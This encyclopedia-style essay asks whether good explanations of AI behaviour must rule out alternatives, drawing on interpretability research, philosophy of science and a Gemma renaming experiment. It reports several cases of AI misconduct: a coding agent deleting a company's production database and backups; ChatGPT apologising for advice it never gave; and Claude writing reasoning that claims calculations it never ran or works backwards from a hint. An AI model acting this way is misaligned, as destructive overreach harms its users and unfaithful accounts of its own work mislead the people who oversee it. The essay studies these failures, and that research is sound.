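# Discriminativeness as a criterion for judging explanations of AI behaviour

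## Kinds of explanation offered for AI behaviour

An explanation of AI behaviour is an account of why an AI system produced a particular output, or why it tends to produce a certain kind of output. Developers want such accounts so they can find faults, and people affected by automated decisions want them so they can contest those decisions. Explanations are hard to produce because nobody writes the rules that a modern AI system follows. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) until the model predicts text well, and people cannot read those numbers as instructions.

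Some explanations sound right but would fit anything the system might have done. Suppose a language model answers 95 when asked for the sum of 36 and 59, and an engineer says it did so because of its training data. This is true, but it would be just as true if the model had answered 94, answered in French, or refused, since everything a trained model does depends somehow on its training data. The explanation therefore gives no reason to expect 95 over any other response.

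An explanation from training data is more useful when it is specific enough to be wrong. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how Anthropic's model Claude adds 36 and 59. Claude could have memorised large addition tables that included the answer, or it could have used the longhand method taught in school, adding 6 and 9, writing down 5 and carrying the 1. When the researchers examined the model's internal computation, they found one pathway that estimated the rough size of the answer and another, running alongside it, that worked out the last digit. The two combined at the end. Memorisation is also an explanation from training data, but it specifies a mechanism, so the researchers could check it against the model's computation and find that it was wrong for this sum.

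### Four kinds of explanation

Most explanations offered for AI behaviour are labels for a network's internal features, attributions of its output to parts of its input, chains of thought, or models' own answers when asked why they did something. They differ in what they are about and in who or what produces them.

A feature is a quantity computed inside a network that is active on some inputs and not on others, and a feature label is a short text describing what the feature responds to. The label describes one component of the system and does not by itself explain any particular answer. The obvious components to label are single neurons. As a network processes a sentence, each layer represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, its activations, and a neuron is one position in such a list. But many neurons have seemed to be active in several unrelated contexts.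 Researchers usually attribute this to superposition, meaning that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It takes the list of activations and rewrites it as a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero, then tries to rebuild the original from the few entries that are not. A musician does something similar on hearing a chord and naming the handful of piano keys that make it up. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, write the rebuilt activations as

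$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where *x* is the original list, *f<sub>i</sub>(x)* is how active feature *i* is, *d<sub>i</sub>* is the pattern of activations that feature *i* contributes, and *b* is a constant. Training lowers the sum of two costs, the squared distance between *x* and its reconstruction and a penalty on the total activity of the features. The distance term keeps the rewriting accurate, while the penalty keeps most entries at zero. The hope is that each entry will then stand for one recognisable thing. The largest autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Its reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% escaped the description.

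The features found by a sparse autoencoder do not come with verbal labels. Researchers commonly get a label by collecting texts on which a feature is active and asking another language model what they have in common, as Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*. The answer is typically 10 to 20 tokens long, according to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). The labelling model then uses only its own description to predict where the feature will be active in other text. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

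Templeton and colleagues needed several tests to find a good label for one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature was active on a short Python program in which the variable name "right" was misspelled as "rihgt". The labels "errors in code", "something odd in Python" and "typing mistakes" all fitted this example. The feature was also active when they put the same misspelling into programs in C and Scheme, but not when they put it into walking directions in English. It was active again on a division by zero, which involved no misspelling. Each test ruled out a label that had fitted all the earlier examples. They concluded that the feature responds to a broad variety of errors in code, but added that they had not shown it to cover every kind.

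Such tools are now widely available. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) provides sparse autoencoders for every layer of the company's Gemma 3 models, and one displayed feature is labelled "Online scams and fraudulent emails". Cammarata disputes the reason for building them in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, and argues that the field misread its classic evidence for superposition and that most neurons in current language models have one main job, so researchers can study them directly. If so, the autoencoder is an unnecessary step, but researchers would still need to label the neurons, as they do the autoencoder's features.

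An attribution is a set of scores for how much each part of the input contributed to one output. An algorithm computes the scores, usually after the model has answered. If a program rates the review "The movie was excellent" as positive, an attribution might put most of the weight on "excellent" and hardly any on "the". For a photograph, the scores go to pixels and are shown as a heat-map over the picture. In many methods the score is a sensitivity, an estimate of how much the output would change if that part of the input changed slightly. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) gives an example in which one score per part can't capture how the effect of a change depends on its size and on what else changes. Someone thinks a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. Learning that it has three wings would not change the person's mind, because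 it must have lost one, but learning that it has two might suggest a fly. To accept that it is a spider, the person would need to learn both that it has eight legs and that it has no wings.

A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Because the model reads this text while writing the answer, the chain can be part of what causes the answer, which a label or a heat-map never is. However, the chain does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. When Anthropic gave Claude a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the researchers found internal features for the intermediate step in its written reasoning, the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had run a calculation of which they could find no trace. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing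 steps that would lead there. Faithful and unfaithful reasoning look much alike in the text. Models can also reason without writing every step down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

The most familiar kind of explanation is the self-report, a model's answer to a question about its own behaviour or internal state. For example, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a platform for car rental businesses, in nine seconds, and the founder, Jer Crane, asked it why. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* quotes part of the reply: "I guessed instead of verifying." This apparent admission describes a readiness to act without checking. It would fit equally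 well if the agent had misread a file name or had mistaken the live database for a test copy, so it leaves out the specific error, which Crane would want to know.

Models will explain their own behaviour even when the behaviour never happened. AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* describes an exchange in which ChatGPT was accused of having advised a start-up to hire a giraffe as its chief executive. ChatGPT had given no such advice, but it apologised anyway.

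A narrower question can get a self-report that makes a testable prediction. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, asked the language model Llama2 whether a candidate with a biology degree suited a senior software post, and it answered no. They then asked it to edit the résumé, in five words or fewer, so that it would answer yes. It replaced the biology degree with one in computer science, and in a fresh session it answered yes to the edited résumé. A no would have counted against the explanation. Madsen and colleagues also had models list the words that mattered to a verdict. Such a list is both an attribution and a self-report, so the kinds of explanation can overlap.

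### Plausibility and faithfulness

When Anthropic asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, Claude described carrying the 1, the standard method taught in school. This did not match what the researchers had observed inside the model. Anthropic guesses that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such a guide.

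*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process that actually led to the output. Claude's account of its sum is highly plausible but not very faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think this combination may be the worst one in legal settings, because a judge shown a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, will believe that the program reasoned that way.

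*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews research on "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a reason but carry no information. In one study, they still made people markedly more willing to agree with an AI classifier than no explanation did. The missing information can matter when people have to use the explanation. In an earlier experiment by the same team, people solving chess puzzles did significantly better on tests after explanations they could act on than after placebic ones.

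Comparing an explanation with the true cause of the behaviour would be a better test than how convincing it is, but usually nobody knows the true cause. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to recognise a faithful explanation would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can compile a set of correct explanations to check against. Seeing whether an explanation helps its readers is not enough either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decides.

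Looking inside the model, as Anthropic did with the sum, gets closer to the cause but is slow and partial. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, that some of what it showed might be an artefact of the tools, and that analysing a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human effort. Newer methods that put internal states into words may also misrepresent what the model is doing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one language model to describe a set of activations and another to rebuild the activations from the description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward faithfulness, so the researchers checked their case studies by independent means.

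Researchers therefore use proxies, such as editing the input to see whether the output changes as the explanation implies, or measuring whether the explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do. Self-reports can help with such predictions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), explanations from the best-performing models corrected roughly a third of the predictions that were wrong without them. But the proxies rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Self-reports have a further problem because asking a model to explain its decision may alter the decision, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out.

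An explanation that is guaranteed to be faithful can still mislead. Some systems first select a few words of a text and then classify the text from those words alone, so the selected words are all that the classifying part receives. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, observe that the selecting part could decide the classification itself and signal it through the position of the words, for example by choosing words near the beginning for a good review and near the end for a bad one. To test whether position carried this information, they trained a separate classifier on the positions alone. For one such system, this classifier was right on 69% of film reviews, where guessing would be right half the time. This does not prove that the system used the signal, but nothing in the design prevented it. If it did, a reader who looked for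 reasons in the meaning of the selected words would have missed how the system classified the review.

So an explanation can be convincing, or faithful in this narrow sense, without giving people what they usually want from one. Mittelstadt and colleagues, drawing on philosophy and the social sciences, hold that a why-question calls for a contrastive answer, which says why this happened and not that. A related but stricter demand is that an explanation should count as good only if it rules out alternatives. This demand can apply to the explanation itself, the evidence for it, or the score used to grade it. In each case, ruling out alternatives is not enough to make an explanation good. An explanation can rule out a great deal and be false, like "It carried the 1", or be true and rule out nothing, like "because of its training data". Whether a good explanation must rule out alternatives remains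 an open question.

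## What it means for an explanation to discriminate

Google's language model Gemma-3-27B usually misreads a function called randomNum(max, min) when asked to explain the 50-line animation script that contains it. The function picks a random number from 0 up to (but not including) 1, multiplies it by max, rounds down and adds min. So randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gives the range as 2 to 9. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, a study of how to test explanations of model behaviour, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) sampled 30 responses and found this mistake in 26 of them. When they renamed the parameters a and b and left the rest of the code unchanged, they found it in only one of 30 new responses.

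The names may have misled Gemma, since "max" suggests a largest value but is a multiplier in this function. Gemma may also be unable to do the arithmetic, or it may just sometimes make mistakes. Asking which of these explanations is "discriminating" could be a question about the explanation itself, the evidence for it, or the score somebody gives it.

An explanation discriminates between behaviours if, supposing it were true, the system would be much less likely to do some things than others. If the names misled Gemma, the mistake should become rare once the names are removed, so 26 mistakes in a second batch would be very surprising. The explanation that Gemma just sometimes makes mistakes doesn't discriminate in this way, because no number of mistakes would be very surprising if it were true.

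A piece of evidence discriminates between two rival explanations if it is much more likely if one is true than if the other is. The single mistake after the renaming discriminates between misleading names and bad arithmetic, because bad arithmetic would still lead to many mistakes after the names changed. The 26 mistakes on the original prompt do not, because either explanation would lead to many mistakes there.

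A score discriminates between explanations if it ranks good ones above bad ones, which requires a standard for what counts as good. When that standard is faithfulness, researchers use the term "diagnosticity" for how often the score ranks faithful explanations above unfaithful ones.

Any one of these can hold without the other two. Take the explanation that the surrounding animation code confuses Gemma. It discriminates between behaviours, because on this view the mistake should disappear when Gemma sees the function by itself. But the original 26 mistakes are as likely on this explanation as on the one about names, so they don't discriminate between the two, and neither would a score for clear writing. (Karvonen and colleagues did run the test. Given the function alone, Gemma still got the range wrong about 93% of the time.)

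Evidence can also discriminate in favour of an explanation that rules out almost nothing. One correct response refutes "Gemma always gets this wrong" but is consistent with "Gemma sometimes gets this wrong", which barely helps predict what Gemma will do next. A length-based score would be about the same for both explanations, since they differ by one word.

A score can discriminate between two explanations even when neither explanation discriminates between possible outcomes. For example, suppose a program sorts pictures by colour and has so far sorted only red circles and blue squares. One person says that colour has something to do with the sorting, and another says that shape does. Both explanations fit the pictures sorted so far, and neither implies where any particular picture will go. A grader who has read the program's code can still correctly give the first explanation full marks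 and the second none.

### What a theory forbids

The idea that a good explanation excludes some behaviours has a famous source in the philosophy of science. Popper (1957), in *Science*, recalls telling the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919 about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case easily, without having seen the child. Popper gives the example of a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. On Adler's theory, both men felt inferior and needed to prove their daring, the first by committing a crime and the second by attempting the rescue. Freud's theory fitted both men just as easily. Popper could think of no human behaviour that either theory would fail to fit, and he came to see this as a weakness, although the theories' admirers counted it as a strength.

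He contrasts them with Einstein's theory of gravitation. It implied that the sun's gravity bends passing starlight, so stars close to the sun should appear shifted slightly away from it in photographs taken during an eclipse. Nobody would have expected this before Einstein, and photographs that clearly showed no shift would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded that a good scientific theory is a prohibition, and that "the more a theory forbids, the better it is".

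Popper's question was narrower than the one about explanations of AI behaviour. He wanted to tell science from pseudo-science, and he writes that neither the truth nor the exactness of the theories worried him. He thought that much of what Freud and Adler wrote was important and might one day belong to a testable psychology. So a theory that rules out a great deal risks being wrong, but one still has to test whether it is.

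Explanations of language models also rarely forbid an outcome strictly. A model samples its responses partly at random, so even if the names mislead it, it might get the range right 30 times in a row by luck. For these explanations, "forbids" has to mean "makes very unlikely", which is a matter of degree.

### Why this rather than that

How much an explanation needs to exclude depends on what someone wants to know. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question, so a theory of explanation has to start with such questions. Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, gives van Fraassen's form for them as "Why P, in contrast to the other members of X?", where P is the topic and X is the contrast class. The asker assumes that P is true and that the other members of X are false.

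People often leave the contrast class unstated, and others can misidentify it. A journalist supposedly asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and he replied, "That's where the money is." This is a good answer to why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed at all. Explanations of AI systems can also miss the intended contrast. Miller imagines a program that correctly identifies a picture of a crow. The beak, feathers and wings could explain the label, but not why the program chose "crow" rather than "magpie", because magpies have them too. A good answer to that question would have to mention a difference, such as the magpie's white colouring.

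In *Making a Difference*, Lipton works out what such an answer must contain. Of two patients, Smith and Jones, only Smith has developed paresis, a form of partial paralysis that syphilis can cause. Smith rather than Jones has paresis because only Smith had untreated syphilis. Smith's paresis did not protect Jones, and the explanation does not need to show that it did. If Jones had also had untreated syphilis, Smith's syphilis would still be a cause of his paresis, but it would no longer explain why he rather than Jones developed it.

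Lipton's difference condition, as Miller quotes it, makes this general. A good answer to "why P rather than Q?" names a cause of P and adds that no corresponding event happened in the case where Q failed to occur. The second requirement distinguishes the condition from an earlier proposal by David Lewis, who asked only for a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q. Lewis explained why he visited Monash University rather than Oxford by citing his invitation from Monash. Lipton objects that Oxford might have invited him too. The Monash invitation would then still pass Lewis's test, because it would not have been a cause of going to Oxford, but it would not explain his choice.

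The renaming experiment fits the difference condition well. The original prompt corresponds to Smith and the renamed one to Jones, since the names max and min are present in the first and absent from the second. Lipton notes that his condition resembles John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which one infers a cause by comparing a case where the effect occurs with a similar case where it does not. Aizawa (2025), in *Lipton and Inference to the Best Explanation*, criticises this link, objecting that Lipton applies his theory to experiments without much close reading of experimental work. Lipton adds that the ideal comparison would be between Smith and Smith as he would have been without paresis, which is impossible to make. Researchers can come close with a language model, because they can run the same model again on the same prompt with one thing changed.

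Anyone comparing two cases still has to decide what counts as one difference. Lipton leaves open how his condition should work when the cases differ in several ways, and the renaming changed two names at once. When Karvonen and colleagues replaced only max, Gemma got the range right about 83% of the time, and when they replaced only min, about 93%. So neither name does much harm alone, and the difference that matters is whether both are present.

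The explanation also works for some contrasts and not for others. It explains why Gemma gives a range that stops near max rather than the correct range, but not why it gives 2 to 9 rather than 2 to 10. A largest value of 10 would suit the name "max" at least as well, so explaining that choice requires a further cause, perhaps programmers' habit of leaving the upper limit out of a range.

In all these questions, the alternatives are things that might have happened, such as another patient falling ill, another bird, or another answer. A rival explanation is a different kind of alternative because it gives another account of why the same thing happened. Choosing between rival explanations requires evidence.

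### Weighing rival explanations

Popper's own rules contain the main idea. A confirmation should count, he wrote, only if the event would have been unexpected without the theory. The statistician I. J. Good gave this sort of comparison a number, the weight of evidence. For evidence *E* and two rival hypotheses *H* and *H′*, it is

$$W = \log \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid H')}$$

where *P(E | H)* is the probability of the evidence if *H* is true. The weight is positive if the evidence favours *H*, negative if it favours *H′*, and zero if both make it equally likely. A weight near zero means that the evidence does not discriminate between the two, however well it fits either.

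Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, give a medical example. Suppose a fever is twice as likely in a patient who has flu as in one who doesn't. The weight of evidence for flu is then log 2, and learning of the fever doubles the odds of flu. Whether the patient probably has flu is another matter. If the odds were 1 to 99 before, they are now 2 to 99, and the patient most likely does not have it. In general,

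$$\log \frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(H' \mid E)} = \log \frac{P(H)}{P(H')} + W$$

The term on the left compares the hypotheses after the evidence is considered, and the first term on the right compares them before. Separating the weight from the starting odds is useful because people, including experts, tend to neglect the starting odds. The weights of several pieces of evidence can also be added together, provided that the probability of each piece is calculated given those already counted.

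Evidence that discriminates between explanations may be scarcer than explanations to test. Karvonen and colleagues described four puzzling behaviours to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause of each. In at least 60% of attempts at each behaviour, each model's first three guesses included the cause that earlier researchers had identified with an interpretability tool. The study covered only four cases, but it suggests that thinking of the right explanation is often easier than testing it.

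### The renaming result in numbers

We can compare the three explanations of Gemma's mistake. If the 30 responses after the renaming are independent and each has the same chance *p* of containing the mistake, the probability that exactly one of them contains it is 30 × *p* × (1 − *p*)<sup>29</sup>.

If misleading names caused the mistake, it should be rare without them. If we set *p* to 5% as an illustrative value for "rare", the probability of exactly one mistake in 30 is about 0.34.

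If Gemma cannot do the arithmetic, renaming should leave the error rate at 26 in 30, because the arithmetic is the same. At that rate, the probability of making only one mistake in 30 is about 10<sup>−24</sup>.

"It sometimes errs" gives no error rate, so we have to assign probabilities to the possible error counts before comparing it with anything. An even-handed choice is to treat every count from 0 to 30 as equally likely, which also follows from treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Each of the 31 possible counts then has a probability of 1/31, or about 0.03.

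| Explanation | Expected after renaming | Probability of 1 mistake in 30 | Probability of 26 mistakes in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The names misled Gemma | 5% error rate | 0.34 | 3 × 10<sup>−30</sup> |
| Gemma cannot do the arithmetic | 87% error rate | 10<sup>−24</sup> | 0.21 |
| Gemma sometimes errs | every count equally likely | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The result nearly rules out the arithmetic explanation. Gemma's responses to the original prompt were already evidence against it, because Gemma typically calculated each step correctly and then gave a range that contradicted its calculation.

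Gemma erred once, which is consistent with the vague explanation. But this result is about ten times as likely if the names were to blame, a weight of about 2.4 in natural logarithms. The names explanation puts 98% of its probability on counts from 0 to 4. The vague explanation rules out no count, so it puts only 16% there and spreads the rest over 26 others. Because probabilities must add up to one, this leaves less probability for the count that occurred.

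In return, the vague explanation could never be badly wrong, so it does better than more specific explanations when those are false. If Gemma had made 26 mistakes again, the vague explanation would have given that count a probability about 10<sup>28</sup> times as high as the names explanation would. If Gemma had made ten, the vague explanation would have done better than both of the others, because the names explanation gives that count a probability of about one in a million and the arithmetic explanation gives it far less.

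The names explanation would have kept its advantage at any rate from about 0.2% to 15%, not only at 5%, because each of these rates gives a single mistake a probability above 1/31. At 20%, that probability is about 0.009, so the advantage is lost. The rate has to be chosen before anyone looks at the result. Otherwise a defender of any explanation could pick whatever number fits best, and the explanation would accommodate different results as easily as Adler's does.

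Further tests add to the evidence. With the neutral names "multiplier" and "offset", Gemma was right about 90% of the time, or wrong in about 3 of 30 responses. This result has a probability of about 0.13 under the names explanation, assuming a 5% error rate, and about 0.03 under an explanation that again treats all counts as equally likely. Together, the two results favour the names explanation by a factor of about 40.

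Tests with other names showed that this explanation had to be refined. When Karvonen and colleagues called the parameters "upper" and "lower", Gemma was wrong about 57% of the time, compared with about 20% for "range" and "offset". If only the exact words "max" and "min" could mislead Gemma, the 57% error rate would be almost impossible. The explanation that fits all the results is that names mislead Gemma more when they more strongly suggest the limits of a range. Even after the researchers added a comment to the code stating what each parameter does, Gemma got the range wrong about 73% of the time.

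### From rival explanations to rival answers

Good's formula compares rival hypotheses about the world. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues used it to explain the output of classifiers, programs that assign each input to one of several classes. Their hypotheses *H* and *H′* are classes that the classifier might have chosen, and the evidence is the input. The weight measures how strongly each part of the input favours one class over another, according to the model. It can therefore help answer contrastive questions about the classifier's behaviour, such as why it chose one class rather than another.

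When there are many classes, comparing the chosen one with all the others at once is not very informative. A doctor would learn little from the total evidence for flu against a hundred thousand other diseases. The method rules out classes in stages instead. It might first show why the model favoured viral diseases over bacterial ones, then why it favoured flu over other viral diseases. At each stage the user sees the starting odds, the weight of each feature or group of features, and the total. If each stage removes about half of the remaining classes, narrowing a thousand classes to one takes about ten stages.

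In *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, an earlier version of the work, Alvarez-Melis, Daumé and colleagues applied the method to a classifier of breast tumours. The classifier labelled one sample malignant because the concavity and compactness of the cells pointed strongly towards malignancy, even though the starting odds and the sample's radius and area pointed slightly the other way. A plain list of important features could easily have hidden this conflict. For a handwritten digit, the method showed which patches of the image favoured 9 or 4 over 3 or 7. These patches looked different from the same parts of a typical 3 or 7.

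In a study reported in the later work, ten machine-learning practitioners used the method to examine a model that sorted news articles into six categories. Most could answer questions such as why the model had not predicted certain categories, although some struggled with the idea of starting odds. All ten used the same tool, so the study cannot show whether they would have done better or worse with another kind of explanation.

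A more serious difficulty is that the formula needs the probability of the input given each class, which most classifiers do not compute. A second model must estimate it from the classifier's predictions. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues found that such estimates can be accurate, but they tested this with a classifier and a second model that both treat features as independent within each class. They acknowledge that the test leaves out the error that arises when this assumption is wrong. If the estimate is poor, the method could produce a chart that sharply separates flu from its alternatives but misrepresents how the classifier separated them.

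### Truth, simplicity, detail and faithfulness

An explanation can discriminate between behaviours and still be false, as with Claude's account of carrying the 1 and the arithmetic explanation of Gemma's mistake. It can also be true without ruling out any behaviour. Lipton, in *What Good Is an Explanation?*, writes that he is unimpressed when students explain a late essay by starting with the Big Bang. The Big Bang is among the causes of the late essay, but also of every essay that arrived on time.

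Simplicity is also distinct from discriminativeness. The names explanation and the arithmetic explanation are about equally simple, but the renaming result separates them by more than 20 orders of magnitude. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues list contrast and economy as separate principles of good explanation, and the two can conflict. The final account of Gemma's mistake is that both names matter and some names mislead more than others. This is more complicated than "the names misled it", but it also rules out more.

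Detail often helps an explanation discriminate, because a detailed explanation has more in it that could be wrong, but it helps only if it bears on what the system will do. Lipton supposes that decayed wiring caused a fire, and that page 17 of the accident report describes this. Someone who says the fire happened because of the event reported on page 17 has identified the right event precisely. But the fire would have happened with or without the report, so the detail about the page doesn't help explain why there was a fire rather than none.

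Faithfulness concerns the process that produced the output, which an explanation can leave unknown even if it discriminates well between behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues make no claim about Gemma's internal computation. Gemma might be drawing on similar functions from its training data in which max was the upper limit, or it might be using the word's ordinary meaning when it sums up. Either would produce many mistakes with the original names and few with a and b. A faithful description may also not discriminate between behaviours at all. Saying that Gemma multiplied lists of numbers by its learned weights accurately describes how it got the range wrong, but would be just as accurate if Gemma had got it right.

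## The argument that a good explanation must rule out alternatives

The case for expecting explanations to exclude something starts from what people use them for. In its simplest form it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An explanation of a system's behaviour is worth having because it tells people what the system would do in other cases.
2. An account that fits every case equally well tells them nothing of the kind.
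3. So a good explanation must exclude something.

The other cases can be hypothetical as well as future ones. Even if Jer Crane never again gives a coding agent access to his company's database, he could still want to know what would have stopped the one that deleted it. Woodward (2025), in *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation*, holds that explanations answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. In his example from quantum mechanics, the Schrödinger equation gives the probability that a particle will get through a barrier. On his view, the equation explains this probability because it also shows how the probability would change with a different barrier or a particle of different energy. Karvonen and colleagues apply a similar idea to language models, judging an explanation by whether it helps predict the model's responses to edited prompts.

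The argument works only if predicting other cases, real or imagined, is the sole reason for wanting an explanation. If there are other reasons, an explanation could exclude nothing and still be good. The conclusion also does not imply that an explanation gets better the more it excludes, or that excluding a lot is enough to make it good.

### Bold explanations can be false

One behaviour that Karvonen and colleagues investigated shows why excluding a lot is not enough. A user asked a language model to convert some code to MATLAB, a language for numerical computing, and the model replaced the user's data with a sine wave. The researchers traced this to the model's strong tendency to plot sine waves in MATLAB. The tendency appeared in other MATLAB prompts they tested, but never with R or JavaScript.

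A broader explanation would be that the model inserts a sine wave whenever it converts code, whatever the language. This excludes more, because it rules out the model keeping the user's data in R and JavaScript as well as in MATLAB. But it is false, because the model does keep the user's data in R and JavaScript.

A bold false explanation can leave people worse off than no explanation. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to other models, which had to predict the effects of editing the prompt. The explanations helped weak models make these predictions but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

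A simple scoring rule shows how this can happen. Suppose a reader estimates the probability that an edit will change the model's behaviour, and the penalty is the squared difference between that probability and the result (1 for a change, 0 for no change). A reader who always says 50% gets a penalty of 0.25 each time. If a bold explanation moves this reader to 95% or 5%, the penalty falls to 0.0025 when the explanation is right and rises to 0.9025 when it is wrong. Such explanations must therefore be right 72.5% of the time for the reader to do as well as without them. For a better reader, whose average penalty without help is 0.15, they must be right about 84% of the time.

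### Explanations valued for understanding

People also want explanations in order to understand, whether or not they need a prediction. The philosopher Carl Hempel, whose account shaped most later work on explanation, thought that explanations provide understanding by showing that the event "was to be expected". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* describes his view that an explanation is an argument that derives the event from particular circumstances and general laws. His account does not require a comparison with other cases.

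In *Statistical Explanation*, Salmon (1971) collected arguments that fit Hempel's pattern but explain nothing. In one, a sample of table salt dissolved in water because someone had cast a dissolving spell on it, and all salt under such a spell dissolves in water. In another, John Jones avoided pregnancy because he regularly took his wife's birth control pills, and every man who does so avoids pregnancy. In both arguments, the premises are true and the event follows from them, but the salt would have dissolved without the spell and Jones would not have become pregnant without the pills.

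These examples support the idea that understanding depends on knowing what would have happened otherwise. They also show that requiring an explanation to "exclude something" is not strict enough. The spell explanation meets that requirement, since it implies that salt under the spell will not stay solid, but it fails because salt without the spell doesn't stay solid either. A good explanation must imply that the outcome would have been different, or at least more or less likely, if the thing it cites had been different.

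One could also object that different people need explanations for different purposes. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) defines an explanation relative to an audience, a language and a purpose. A patient can understand that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by slowing a racing heart, even if they can't follow the clinical trials that support this. If the purpose is only to reassure the patient, ruling out alternatives may seem unnecessary.

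Yet Merry and colleagues still require an explanation to include a hypothesis that someone can check. The one about beta-blockers would be wrong if the drugs calmed people without affecting their heart rate. They conclude that attributions are not explanations by themselves, because a list of scores contains no claim about how the model behaves. An explanation's purpose therefore affects what it should exclude and who must be able to check it, but it must still exclude something. Someone could reject their definition and value an explanation only for reassurance, but then a placebic explanation, which contains no information, could be as good as any other.

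### Generating hypotheses and choosing between them

An explanation can also help researchers decide where to look, even if it is partly wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend their natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's internal states in words, partly for this reason. The descriptions usually get the theme right but sometimes contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, for example, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions.

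The clearest success involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. Before one answer in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka, which might have been the trigger, but the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions led the researchers to look in the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English paired with answers that were still in the original language.

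Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the autoencoders, question whether anyone needed the tool to think of this. They were responding to a common argument that interpretability tools are too unreliable to trust but are well suited to generating hypotheses. If so, it would be unfair to test the tools on discriminating between hypotheses. To test how hard it is to generate the hypotheses, the researchers described four behaviours from the autoencoder study to two older Claude models, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, and asked them to guess the causes. The table shows how many of each model's ten attempts gave the cause found with the tool as the first guess, and how many gave it among the first three.

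| Behaviour | Cause found with the tool | Opus 4.1, first guess / first three | Opus 4.5, first guess / first three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers an English prompt in Russian | Mismatched prompts and answers in the training data | 9 / 10 | 3 / 6 |
| Gives the right answer and ignores a calculator's wrong one | The model had already worked out the answer | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Completes a rhyming couplet | The model has a rhyme word in mind before starting the second line | 2 / 8 | 7 / 10 |
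| Keeps stating a wrong answer that its own reasoning contradicts | The model had memorised the wrong answer in training | 10 / 10 | 6 / 10 |

Both guessing models' training data ended before the autoencoder study appeared, so they could not have memorised it. They might still have come across the couplet finding, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues were repeating an earlier result about Claude Haiku 3.5. The researchers also knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, and could have hinted at them unintentionally.

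Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model will rarely need more than 10 to 100 guesses to reach an approximately correct hypothesis. If they are right, most of the work is choosing among the guesses. Starting from 100 equally plausible guesses, finding the right one would take about seven tests, even if every test eliminated half of those remaining. In their evaluation runs, an automated investigator performed roughly 10 to 15 experiments on each behaviour, aiming to refute the main rivals as well as to confirm the favoured hypothesis.

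They accept that generating hypotheses is valuable in other work, such as scanning many transcripts for anything unusual or guessing what hidden quirk someone has trained into a model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* describes a related use outside the study of model behaviour. Its method proposes features of a text that predict an outcome. For example, it might propose that whether a headline mentions being surprised or shocked predicts its clicks. The evidence for the method is that its hypotheses match known answers on artificial data and predict outcomes better on real data. So even here, the support for a hypothesis comes from predictions that could fail.

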